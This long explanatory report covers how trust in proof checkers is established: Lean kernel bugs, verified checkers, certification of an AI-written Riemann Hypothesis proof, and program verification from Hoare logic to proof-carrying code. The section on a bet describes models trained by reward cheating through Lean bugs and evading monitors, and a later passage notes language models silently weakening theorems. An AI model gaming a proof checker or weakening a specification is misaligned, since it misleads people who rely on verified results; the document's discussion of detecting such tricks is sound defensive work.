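In Lean and Rocq, the kernel itself contains the code for defining new data types, defining functions that call themselves, and running those functions during a proof. In Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light, code outside the kernel does this work. When a user defines a type of trees, that code builds the trees from simpler existing objects, then proves through the kernel that they behave as trees should. This code is laborious to write, but if it contains a mistake, the kernel rejects a step and the definition fails. The same mistake inside Lean's kernel led it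 to accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Paulson observes that only systems that store proofs as terms seem to need so much in the kernel.

A larger kernel that can run functions keeps stored proofs much shorter, because a proof can contain a single instruction to compute instead of every step of a calculation. Another reason for the larger kernel is that many users of Lean and Rocq want definitions they can run as programs.

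The Lean developers replied that the Collatz bug was a mistake in the implementation and did not affect the underlying logic. Breitner makes the same defence, adding that the theory behind nested data types, which reduces them to simpler ones, had always seemed plausible to him, but that the code involves complicated bookkeeping where mistakes were more likely. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Lean's logic is inconsistent, but it does not address Paulson's objection that people have to trust the bookkeeping at all.

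Breitner has since shown that they may not have to. His tool lean-inductive-models, announced in August, takes any data type a Lean user can define, builds it from five very basic ones, and produces ordinary Lean proofs that the result behaves correctly. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's proofs of False. On the Arena, the checker that uses this method rejects all 97 invalid proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones. It checks Mathlib in 36.0 minutes, compared with 33.7 for the official kernel. So, for data types at least, Lean can have most of what Paulson asks for, with checking taking about 7% longer.

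### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner considers verified checkers the real solution. A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only good proofs.

Carneiro divides what must be proved about Lean into two parts. The first is that whatever the checker accepts follows from the written rules of Lean's logic, and the second is that those rules can't be used to prove False. He has said he worries more about the first part, because a large program leaves so much room for trivial errors, and the bugs of 2026 support his concern.

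One can prove that the rules never lead to *False* by giving every Lean expression a meaning in set theory and showing that each rule preserves truth under that reading. A statement becomes a set that would contain any proof of it, and *False* becomes the empty set, so it has no proof. This argument needs somewhat stronger assumptions than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Lean arranges its types in an endless series of levels, each containing the ones below, to avoid paradoxes such as those caused by a set of all sets. Representing a level requires a set so large that no standard operation on smaller sets can reach it. The size of such a set is called an inaccessible cardinal, and ZFC cannot prove that any exist. Carneiro had already shown on paper that Lean is consistent if, for every number *n*, ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

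Turning the soundness argument into a machine-checked proof is taking years. Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to do this for a checker that is written in Lean and can check all of Mathlib. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026) reported in January that nobody had yet formalized the soundness proof. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that an AI system had finished the theory, but nobody had published it.

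Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write, already has a soundness proof. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle produces is true under the standard set-theoretic reading of its logic. The proof covers Candle's machine code, so users don't have to trust a compiler either. HOL Light's logic is much simpler than Lean's, which makes such a proof easier.

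Breitner did not want to wait for lean4lean, so in late July he tried something less ambitious with Claude's help. He modified nanoda to justify each step in a small, separate proof system for set theory. If the checker simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. Any proof it accepted would then be sound, even though the checker itself would remain unverified. The prototype handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner abandoned it because it was too slow. It had to carry long set-theoretic statements around and repeat type checks that an ordinary checker can skip.

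He then wrote con-leche, a verified checker in Lean, which people used in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. It checks Mathlib in 17.0 minutes, about half the time the official kernel takes. It accepts none of the invalid proofs on the Arena, though it declines to judge 3 of them and 6 of the valid ones.

Even after a checker has been proved correct, something must still be taken on trust, partly because of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem, published in 1931, states that no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose someone proved in Lean, with no extra assumptions, that a checker for the whole of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of False. This would be a proof in Lean of Lean's own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem Lean would be inconsistent. A correctness proof for a Lean checker, written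 in Lean, must therefore either assume something that Lean cannot prove or cover only part of the logic. Candle's developers faced the same limit because they did their proof in HOL4, which has essentially the same logic as Candle. They assume that a large enough universe of sets exists.

A self-contained proof would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including its own consistency. The Arena's tests include an export of con-leche itself. con-leche accepts it in about a minute and a half, but some bad checkers would also accept their own exports. The official kernel and nanoda accept the export too, which is better evidence.

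Verifying a checker changes what people have to trust. Instead of thousands of lines of checker code, they trust a statement of what the checker guarantees, the checker that approved the proof of that statement, and axioms about sets that logicians have studied for generations. They also have to trust whatever runs the verified checker. Lean4lean and con-leche are written in Lean and use its runtime, so a proof about their source code would not have ruled out September's memory fault.

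### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof would fool experts within a year. One has worked on formal methods for about eight years and has a background in security. The other writes and reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative. The security specialist wins if someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. Both a bug in Lean and a subtly wrong theorem statement count as flaws. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

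The security specialist expects to win because of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Theorem proving is ideal for this because the checker can give the reward automatically. But models trained this way have repeatedly learned to cheat. If the easiest way to earn the reward is to exploit a bug in Lean, some model will find the bug, and a model that has also learned to get past its developers' monitors may be able to deceive human readers. Security work has also taught the specialist to distrust any claim that a system is safe. Attackers have broken into computers by exploiting the physics of memory chips, a weakness that nobody could have found by reading the code.

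The Lean programmer agrees with much of this and expects both more soundness bugs and AI systems that exploit them, but disagrees about how long a fraud could stay hidden. A proof export cannot run code, so experts can load it safely and examine it with as many tools as they like, and other checks tend to catch a trick that fools the kernel. For example, when the programmer wrote out the false Collatz proof's faulty definition as ordinary Lean source, Lean reported an error before the definition reached the kernel. The commands needed for this sort of cheating are also distinctive enough to find with a text search. The programmer worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, because a model can easily write 100 million lines.

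The Collatz case only somewhat favours the programmer. The bug report came three days after Kumar's publication, but people who reviewed the proof could tell that it was not legitimate, and so could Claude. The statement was also a famous conjecture, which made people suspicious from the start.

So far there is little sign of the behaviour the security specialist fears. Breitner wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. The security specialist suspects that OpenAI may have found some of its bugs when a model cheated in training, but has no evidence of this. The bet, however, concerns only proofs that experts choose to read. A proof about an ordinary software library might have no human readers, and a flaw that two specialists would have spotted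 in an afternoon could then go unnoticed for years.

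## Certifying a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, although nobody yet fully understood it.

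The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. For a number *s* greater than 1, zeta is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi* with *i*² = −1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that at all the other zeros the real part, *a*, is exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

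Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

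Readers therefore could not rely on the author's understanding, and the code was too long for them to read. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its length as 17,374,215 lines, which would take a reviewer about 63 years at 200 lines an hour.

The certifiers used four criteria from "And the proof is checked in Lean", a post on the Xena Project blog: the formal statement must be right, the library must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. The post appeared eight days before the release, so nobody had chosen the criteria to suit this proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met each criterion.

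### The statement

Whoever writes the formal statement can make it too easy to prove, by accident or on purpose. If it covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1, proving it would be a textbook exercise, because zeta has no zeros there. Other mistakes make the statement false. By convention, Lean gives an infinite sum that doesn't converge the value 0, so if zeta were defined by its sum alone, it would equal 0 at every point with a real part of 1 or less.

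Alpöge used a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the work behind it more than a year earlier. The statement is that if zeta is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the definition.

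The theorem's consequences also provide some evidence that Mathlib defines zeta correctly. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that people have since used computers to verify some of its consequences for the distribution of primes. This is a useful test because one can state a fact about primes without mentioning zeta, but the usual derivations of such facts would probably fail if Mathlib's zeta were the wrong function.

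### Compiling the library

When Lean compiles a file, it fills in the steps that the author left to automatic procedures and passes the result to the kernel. Compiling the whole library rules out files that fail to compile or that compile only on the author's computer. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same proof export. One of them, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, kept a public log of his checks. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors on the day of the release.

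A successful build is not enough to show that a theorem has been proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells readers to check that the build includes the file with the main theorem, because a build can succeed without it. An author can also write *sorry* in place of a proof, and Lean will give only a warning. But Lean treats every *sorry* as an axiom, so anyone who lists the theorem's axioms will see it.

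Sutherland listed the axioms behind the library's five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones:

- *propext*: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- *Classical.choice*: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- *Quot.sound*: one can treat equivalent objects as equal, in the way that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

He also compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies and found no differences, which rules out a doctored library.

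A later result shows why the list of axioms matters. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. Its code also compiles, but it assumes three more axioms, which stand for published theorems. Someone still has to check that each axiom matches its theorem, so Root.cz does not count the extension as fully confirmed.

### Comparing the statements

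A theorem's name doesn't show what was proved. An author could define "RiemannHypothesis" to mean 1 = 1, prove that, and present a file whose last line looks right.

To rule this out, the community wrote a *challenge*, a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Comparator, the tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors, then compared the challenge with Alpöge's library. The two statements must match exactly, and so must every definition they depend on, directly or indirectly, down to Lean's basic rules. If Alpöge's code had changed the meaning of "complex number", for example, the comparison would have failed even if the statements looked the same.

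As a result, people need to read only the challenge and the Mathlib definitions behind it. Alpöge and Claude wrote many definitions of their own, but none appear in the statement, so a strange definition in the middle of the proof can't weaken the conclusion as long as every step is valid.

The certifiers repeated the comparison with con-leche, Breitner's verified checker, whose compare mode was written separately. In Sutherland's run, con-leche accepted the challenge's 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms) and confirmed that the library proves all five theorems. One of the five is the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function.

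### Why the checks used an export

Malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines of Lean could have rewritten the challenge or faked a checker's verdict, so the checkers read a 61.6-gigabyte export of the proof instead of the source code.

Somebody still has to run the source code to produce the export, and malicious code could tamper with the file at that point. But tampering couldn't get an incomplete proof accepted, because the checkers run on the finished file, and a complete proof of the challenge is valid however the file was made. Only the challenge and the computer that runs the checkers have to be free of tampering. Sutherland's export of the challenge was identical to one that another user had published.

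### What the checkers found

Sutherland's log for November 20, updated at 22:05 UTC, gives these results.

| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Compiled modules, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | Compiled modules, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after he raised a limit on computing steps |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
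| con-leche, development version | Full export, 1,468,418 declarations | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean 4.36 | Full export | Declined to judge, because they didn't support one data type |
| Official kernel | Full export | Still running, on a single thread |

A check of one module assumes that the modules it imports are correct. The official kernel checked every module, so its results together cover the whole library. A check of the full export takes no module as given and doesn't depend on how Lean stores compiled files.

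*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the official kernel's slow run on the export was still unfinished when Sutherland updated the log on November 22. The communities' statement of November 21 already listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, presumably because someone else's run had finished. It also listed con-ron, another verified checker. The verified checkers' results were especially important because two separately written programs had accepted the false Collatz disproof in July.

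The certification might cause some unease for two reasons. The certifiers develop Lean, so they have a stake in its reputation, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so the AI that helped write the proof also helped run the checkers. But the 7.7-gigabyte export is public, and anyone with a computer that has about 50 gigabytes of memory can download it and run con-leche on it.

On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines, that proves the same five theorems. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day and that his tools found no errors. The shorter version leaves far less room for a hidden trick. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read it in 63 working days instead of 63 years, although dense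 Lean code would take longer.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, where a proof already existed

In August, Claude had written a proof of similar size for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents formalized it in 11 days, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People sometimes suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

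Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument. Wiles presented his proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and he spent a year repairing it before publishing 129 pages in 1995. People would still have his proof if every Lean checker turned out to be faulty, whereas the communities that certified the Riemann Hypothesis had only the Lean code.

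The Fermat project also shows that checking each proof separately may not be enough to verify the full result. The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which compiles each theorem's proof separately and takes as given any other theorems the proof relies on. If theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both proofs could pass without either theorem being proved. So when the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, Claude told the team to describe it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled everything, built it as a single Lean project, and ran Comparator and nanoda.

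The agents had also written some false lemmas. On the last day, one passed a review by a Claude agent, and a second agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. If nobody had noticed, the agents would only have wasted time trying to prove the lemma.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, compiled Claude's code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Claude itself described the code as "not readable as mathematics". About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file. Moving to a newer version of Lean required changes to 26% of the proof files.

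### Accepting a proof without understanding it

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepts that the Riemann Hypothesis is very probably settled because "the computer is extraordinarily picky, way pickier than I am" (Head Topics, *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*). He does not yet understand why the hypothesis is true, and says he still has to work through the argument.

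Mathematicians want to understand a proof partly so that they can use its ideas elsewhere. Alpöge could build on Stepanov's proof because people knew how it worked and could see which step failed for whole numbers. With only a certificate, they would have known little more than that Stepanov's theorem was true. Still, Axiom Math announced its extension of Alpöge's method nine days after the release, so at least some reuse was possible before there was a full explanation.

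Explanations of the proof have begun to appear. Rubinstein has set out the core of the argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes with elliptic curves, a much-studied family of equations. One central idea is to construct quantities that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. (In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 can only be 0.) His 265-page draft still lacks proofs of several intermediate results. AI systems wrote much of two other accounts, which run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. Since no kernel checks ordinary prose, these explanations could contain errors even though the theorem is correct.

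The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. In a statement on December 4, which appeared in Greek as *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας*, the institute said the principles behind the rules still hold, and that a solution must both be correct and win the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It sees value in not rushing the decision.

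## How a program is proved to meet its specification

A proof shows that a statement is true, but a program is a list of instructions, and an instruction such as "add 1 to *i*" is neither true nor false. Proving something about a program therefore requires a way to express claims about what happens when it runs as statements that can be derived from one another by rules. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) provided the standard way to do this.

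### Statements about running code

A *precondition* is a statement that must be true before a piece of code runs, and a *postcondition* is one that must be true when it finishes. A *Hoare triple*, {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, means that if the precondition *P* is true when the code *C* starts, and *C* finishes, then the postcondition *Q* is true at the end. For example, {*x* ≤ 9} *x* := *x* + 1 {*x* ≤ 10} is true. The sign := means that the value on its right is stored in the variable on its left.

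Five rules are enough for simple programs. Hoare's paper has all of them except the one for choices.

- *Assignment*: for *Q* to be true after *x* := *e*, it must be true beforehand with *e* in place of *x*. To get *x* ≤ 10 after *x* := *x* + 1, one needs *x* + 1 ≤ 10 beforehand, which means *x* ≤ 9.
- *Sequence*: from {*P*} *C* {*R*} and {*R*} *D* {*Q*}, conclude {*P*} *C*; *D* {*Q*}.
- *Consequence*: in a proved triple, one may replace *P* with any statement that implies it, and *Q* with any statement that follows from it.
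- *Choice*: from {*P* and *B*} *C* {*Q*} and {*P* and not *B*} *D* {*Q*}, conclude {*P*} if *B* then *C* else *D* {*Q*}.
- *Loop*: from {*I* and *B*} *C* {*I*}, conclude {*I*} while *B* do *C* {*I* and not *B*}.

The statement *I* in the loop rule is an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. It therefore holds after any number of passes, and when the loop stops, *B* is false. If a proof uses these rules, a kernel can check it one line at a time, as it would check *Step* and *Sum* in the toy logic.

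A triple guarantees its postcondition only if the program finishes. Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* by repeatedly subtracting *y*. He proved in 12 lines that when the program ends, *x* equals the remainder plus *y* times the quotient, and the remainder is less than *y*. His precondition allows *y* to be 0, in which case each subtraction changes nothing and the program runs forever. The theorem is still true because it covers only runs that end. UT Austin's *Lecture 5* covers the extreme case, the postcondition "false". No final state can satisfy it, so a program meets it only by never finishing.

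### Finding the largest number in an array

This program finds the largest of the *n* numbers *a*[0], *a*[1], …, *a*[*n* − 1].

```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n do
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The precondition is *n* ≥ 1, because an empty array has no largest element. The postcondition requires *m* to be at least as large as every element and to be one of the elements. Without the second requirement, a program could meet the postcondition by always returning the largest number the computer can store.

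The invariant describes what the program has achieved partway through:

- 1 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*;
- *m* is at least as large as each of *a*[0], …, *a*[*i* − 1];
- *m* is one of the array's elements.

Finding an invariant can take ingenuity, but the rules then produce the remaining work mechanically, in the form of three conditions.

*The invariant holds at the start.* The first two lines set *m* to *a*[0] and *i* to 1. With these values, the invariant is that 1 ≤ 1 ≤ *n*, *a*[0] is at least as large as itself, and *a*[0] is one of the elements. The first part follows from the precondition, and the others are obvious.

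*Each pass preserves the invariant.* Assume that the invariant holds and that *i* < *n*. The pass ends with *i* := *i* + 1, so by the assignment rule the invariant must hold just before that line with *i* + 1 in place of *i*. Since *i* < *n* and both are whole numbers, *i* + 1 ≤ *n*. It remains to show that *m* is an element at least as large as each of *a*[0], …, *a*[*i*]. If *a*[*i*] > *m*, the program stores *a*[*i*] in *m*. The new value is an element, and it exceeds the old *m*, which was at least as large as every element before *a*[*i*]. If *a*[*i*] ≤ *m*, then *m* stays the same and is already large enough.

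*When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition.* The loop stops when *i* < *n* is false. The invariant includes *i* ≤ *n*, so *i* = *n*, and *a*[0], …, *a*[*i* − 1] is the whole array.

These *verification conditions* are ordinary statements about numbers and arrays, not about a running program. A verification tool would add safety conditions. The program must never read outside the array, which holds because it reads *a*[*i*] only when 1 ≤ *i* < *n*. It must also never compute a number too large to store. Hoare described three ways a computer can handle such a number: stop, use the largest number available, or wrap around to 0. If it wraps, *i* + 1 can be smaller than *i*, and a proof that used ordinary arithmetic would be wrong. This loop is safe because *i* + 1 is never more than *n*, which the computer has already stored.

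Proving termination requires a separate argument. The whole number *n* − *i* is never negative, because of the invariant, and each pass reduces it by 1. It starts at *n* − 1, so the loop ends after *n* − 1 passes. If the programmer had forgotten the last line, all three conditions would still hold, but the program would run forever on any array with more than one element.

### Contracts between functions

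A function's precondition and postcondition make up its *contract*. Someone proving a property of code that calls the function must show that the precondition holds at the call, and can then assume the postcondition without looking at the function's body.

Suppose a program draws a bar chart of positive numbers. It calls the function above to find *m*, then divides each number by *m* to get the height of its bar. Because *m* is one of the numbers, it is positive, so the program never divides by zero. Because *m* is at least as large as every number, no bar is taller than 1. Both facts follow from the contract, so they would still hold if the function were completely rewritten. But the contract should also require the function to leave the array unchanged. Otherwise, a function that overwrote every number with 0 and returned 0 would meet the contract.

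Contracts matter most in a large program. Suppose a function calls ten others, each of which can take four different paths. Following the code into all ten would mean considering 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of paths, and more if those functions called others. With contracts, there are only ten facts to consider, one for each function called. A million-line program might consist of 50,000 functions of 20 lines each. The proof for each function involves only its own 20 lines and the contracts of the functions it calls, so many computers or AI agents can work on different functions at once. Changing a function's body requires a new proof only for that function, but changing its contract also requires new proofs for the functions that call it.

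People relying on the whole program need to read only its outermost contracts. If an inner contract is too weak, some caller's proof fails, so the contract can't weaken the final guarantee unnoticed.

When functions call each other, a proof must also show that the calls eventually end. Suppose *f* returns whatever *g* returns, and *g* returns whatever *f* returns. If the proof of each function may assume the other's contract, both can be proved to meet the contract "the result is 7", although neither ever returns. To show that the calls end, the proof must identify some quantity that falls with every call, as *n* − *i* falls with every pass of the loop.

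### Refinement and seL4

A contract suits a function that does one job and stops. An operating system keeps running and responds to events, so its specification is usually an *abstract model*, a simpler description of everything the system may do. *Refinement* means that the model allows everything the implementation does.

The specification of seL4, the operating-system core that Kleppmann used to show how much work proof takes, is a model of this kind. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the system at three levels of detail. For example, the scheduler decides which thread (a task) gets the processor next. In the abstract model, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. At the middle level, it searches a set of queues in order of priority. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays.

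The proof links each state of the implementation to a state of the model, for example by requiring both to have the same threads ready to run. It then shows that whenever two states are linked and the implementation takes a step, the model can take a step that leaves them linked again. By induction, every run of the implementation matches some run of the model. If the C code picks thread B and B is ready, the model can also pick B. If the C code could pick a thread still waiting for input, the model would have no matching step and the proof would fail. The model is about a third the size of the C code, so people can study its behaviour more easily. Any property they prove about the model with Hoare triples also holds for the C code.

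Shared data made the proof laborious. The scheduler's queues are linked lists, and a stray write anywhere in the system could break one, so the team had to prove that every operation left the lists intact. They proved more than 150 invariants, many of them interrelated. In the step from the abstract model to the middle level, proving invariants took about 80% of the effort.

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team expected a similar proof for another such system to take 6 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, says the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C code. The team found 144 defects in the C code while working on the proof, compared with 16 found earlier through use by students and a port to another processor. Many were simple mistakes, such as testing for the wrong value when checking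 for a device interrupt.

Later changes took little work if they affected only one part of the system. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Adding a new kind of access right changed less than 5% of the code, but the developers spent about a year redoing proofs because the change broke invariants throughout the system.

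### A compiler with a proof

Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler was correct. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a compiler that makes most of that assumption unnecessary. Leroy wrote most of CompCert in Coq and proved that if a C program never does anything undefined, such as reading outside an array, the compiled program behaves as the C program prescribes. Any property proved of the C program's visible behaviour therefore holds for the compiled program too.

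CompCert translates a program in 14 passes. Leroy proved separately that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, so the whole chain does too. The proofs use the same method of linked states as seL4, but in the opposite direction. They show that for each step of the original program, the translated program takes matching steps. This is enough because the translated program is deterministic. It can do only one thing in each situation, so if it can do what the original does, it can't also do something different.

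For one difficult task, Leroy verified a checker for the result instead of the code that produces it. A processor has only a few registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, so a compiler must decide which variables share them. An unverified routine proposes an assignment. A small verified checker then tests whether any two variables need the same register at the same time, and the compiler stops if they do.

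CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 76% were proof and 14% were the compiler itself. Its compiled programs ran 12% slower on average than those from GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimisation level. Csmith is a tool that tests compilers on random programs, and its developers later used about six years of processor time looking for cases where CompCert produced wrong code. According to a page on the seL4 website, by early 2011 the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find any such cases with Csmith.

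### Solvers and proof assistants

People verify programs with proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, and also with tools that do much of the proving automatically. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for the language Rust, send the verification conditions to an *SMT solver*, a program that checks whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be made true. To prove a condition, the solver looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If no such values exist, the condition holds.

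Solvers greatly reduce the amount of proof people have to write. A post on Dafny's blog gives the example of a program that finds the square root of *N*, rounded down, by increasing *r* from 0 while (*r* + 1)² ≤ *N*. The programmer supplies the invariant *r*² ≤ *N*, and the solver completes the proof. In an experiment described in the same post, Dafny verified 243 of 326 small programs even with all invariants and other hints removed. Lattuada and colleagues (2023) used Verus to verify a lock that lets threads share data safely. The lock had 145 lines of code and needed only 80 lines of proof, plus 200 lines of specification, and the check took 4.44 seconds. seL4 needed 23 lines of proof per line of code, though an operating system is much harder to verify than a lock.

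These proofs are convenient because the solver guesses which facts to use, but that guessing is also why they break. A solver can't try a general fact on every possible value, so it uses the fact only when it finds an expression that matches a pattern. In *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*, Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada (2025) give an example in which the solver is given the fact that every number in a list is even and has to prove that one particular number in it is even. Whether it succeeds depends on which pattern the programmer chose. Giving the solver additional general facts helps only a little and can slow it down. When Bai and colleagues added 49 facts about lists and other collections to four projects, the number of hints needed fell by 2% to 9%, but the time for one function rose from 34 to 669 milliseconds.

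As a result, a harmless edit or a solver update can make a proof fail even though the program is still correct. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier but that no longer passed with the latest prover. Ochem, whose employer AdaCore sells these tools, expected the repair to take several days, but an AI agent did it in about an hour. Proofs in Lean also break when definitions or libraries change, as happened when the Fermat project moved to a newer version. But a finished proof export contains every step, so the same kernel will keep accepting it, whereas a solver has to find its proof again each time.

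People who use a solver also have to trust much more software. They have to trust the solver, which is far larger than Lean's kernel, as well as the code that translates the program into formulas and the tool's built-in axioms. Bai and colleagues note that Dafny takes many facts about lists and sets as axioms, while Verus assumes fewer and proves the rest.

Amazon has used both approaches. It rebuilt the engine that authorises requests to its cloud services in Dafny over four years, and *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* reports that the engine runs a billion times a second, so solver-based proofs can support large systems. The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules, decided in October 2023 to move its models and proofs from Dafny to Lean, which Cedar (2023) describes as better suited to proofs about the Cedar language itself. The move gave up some automation.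 *A Lean Formalization of Cedar (2024)* notes that in Dafny, the developers only had to state a lemma for the solver to prove it.

The Cedar proofs cover a model written in Lean, but customers run a separate program written in Rust. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, developers compare the two on millions of random inputs before each release. This is strong testing, but it doesn't prove that the two always agree. Verus proves properties of the Rust code itself. A small kernel therefore reduces the trusted base only if the proof also covers the program that people run.

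AI could make proof assistants a more practical choice, because the length of a proof matters less when no person has to write it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs (2026)* describes how Claude took about 96 hours to write a 7,800-line Rocq proof about one pass of a compiler. The paper's author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

### Code that carries its own proof

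Verification is most useful when the person running a program has no reason to trust its author. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system that receives code from a stranger. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, turned their solution into a general method.

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as "the program may read only from the array it receives".
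2. The producer writes the program, adds invariants for its loops, and finds a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient works out the verification conditions from the program that arrived, using the published policy.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes those conditions. If it does, the recipient can run the program as often as they like, without any safety checks while it runs.

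The recipient has to trust the policy, the code that works out the conditions, and the checker. Necula says the checker's central algorithm takes only "a couple of pages of code". The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariants, which come from the producer, because if an invariant is false or too weak, one of the conditions can't be proved.

Suppose an attacker changes *i* < *n* to *i* ≤ *n* in the array program before it reaches the recipient. The program would now read *a*[*n*], which is outside the array. One of the conditions becomes "if *i* ≤ *n*, then *i* < *n*", which is false when *i* = *n*, so no valid proof exists. If the attacker instead changed *a*[*i*] > *m* to *a*[*i*] < *m* and adjusted the proof to match, the program would return the smallest number instead of the largest. It would still pass the check, because the policy requires only that the program read from inside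 the array.

Necula tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages reach an application. Operating systems often ran such filters through a slow interpreter for safety. He wrote filters by hand in machine-level code and attached proofs to them, and they ran ten times faster than the interpreted ones.

A digital signature would have been simpler, but it shows only who produced the code, and Necula points out that even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. A signature is even less useful when the author is an AI, because it would identify the company or the model, and the same model can write a correct program one day and a faulty one the next. A proof must hold for the particular program it comes with. The method also leaves the hard work of constructing the proof to the producer, which suits an AI system that can retry as often as needed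 before sending anything.

However, the recipient must keep control of the policy. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. This would not work in Necula's scheme, because the recipient generates the conditions to be proved, and a proof of weaker conditions would fail the check.

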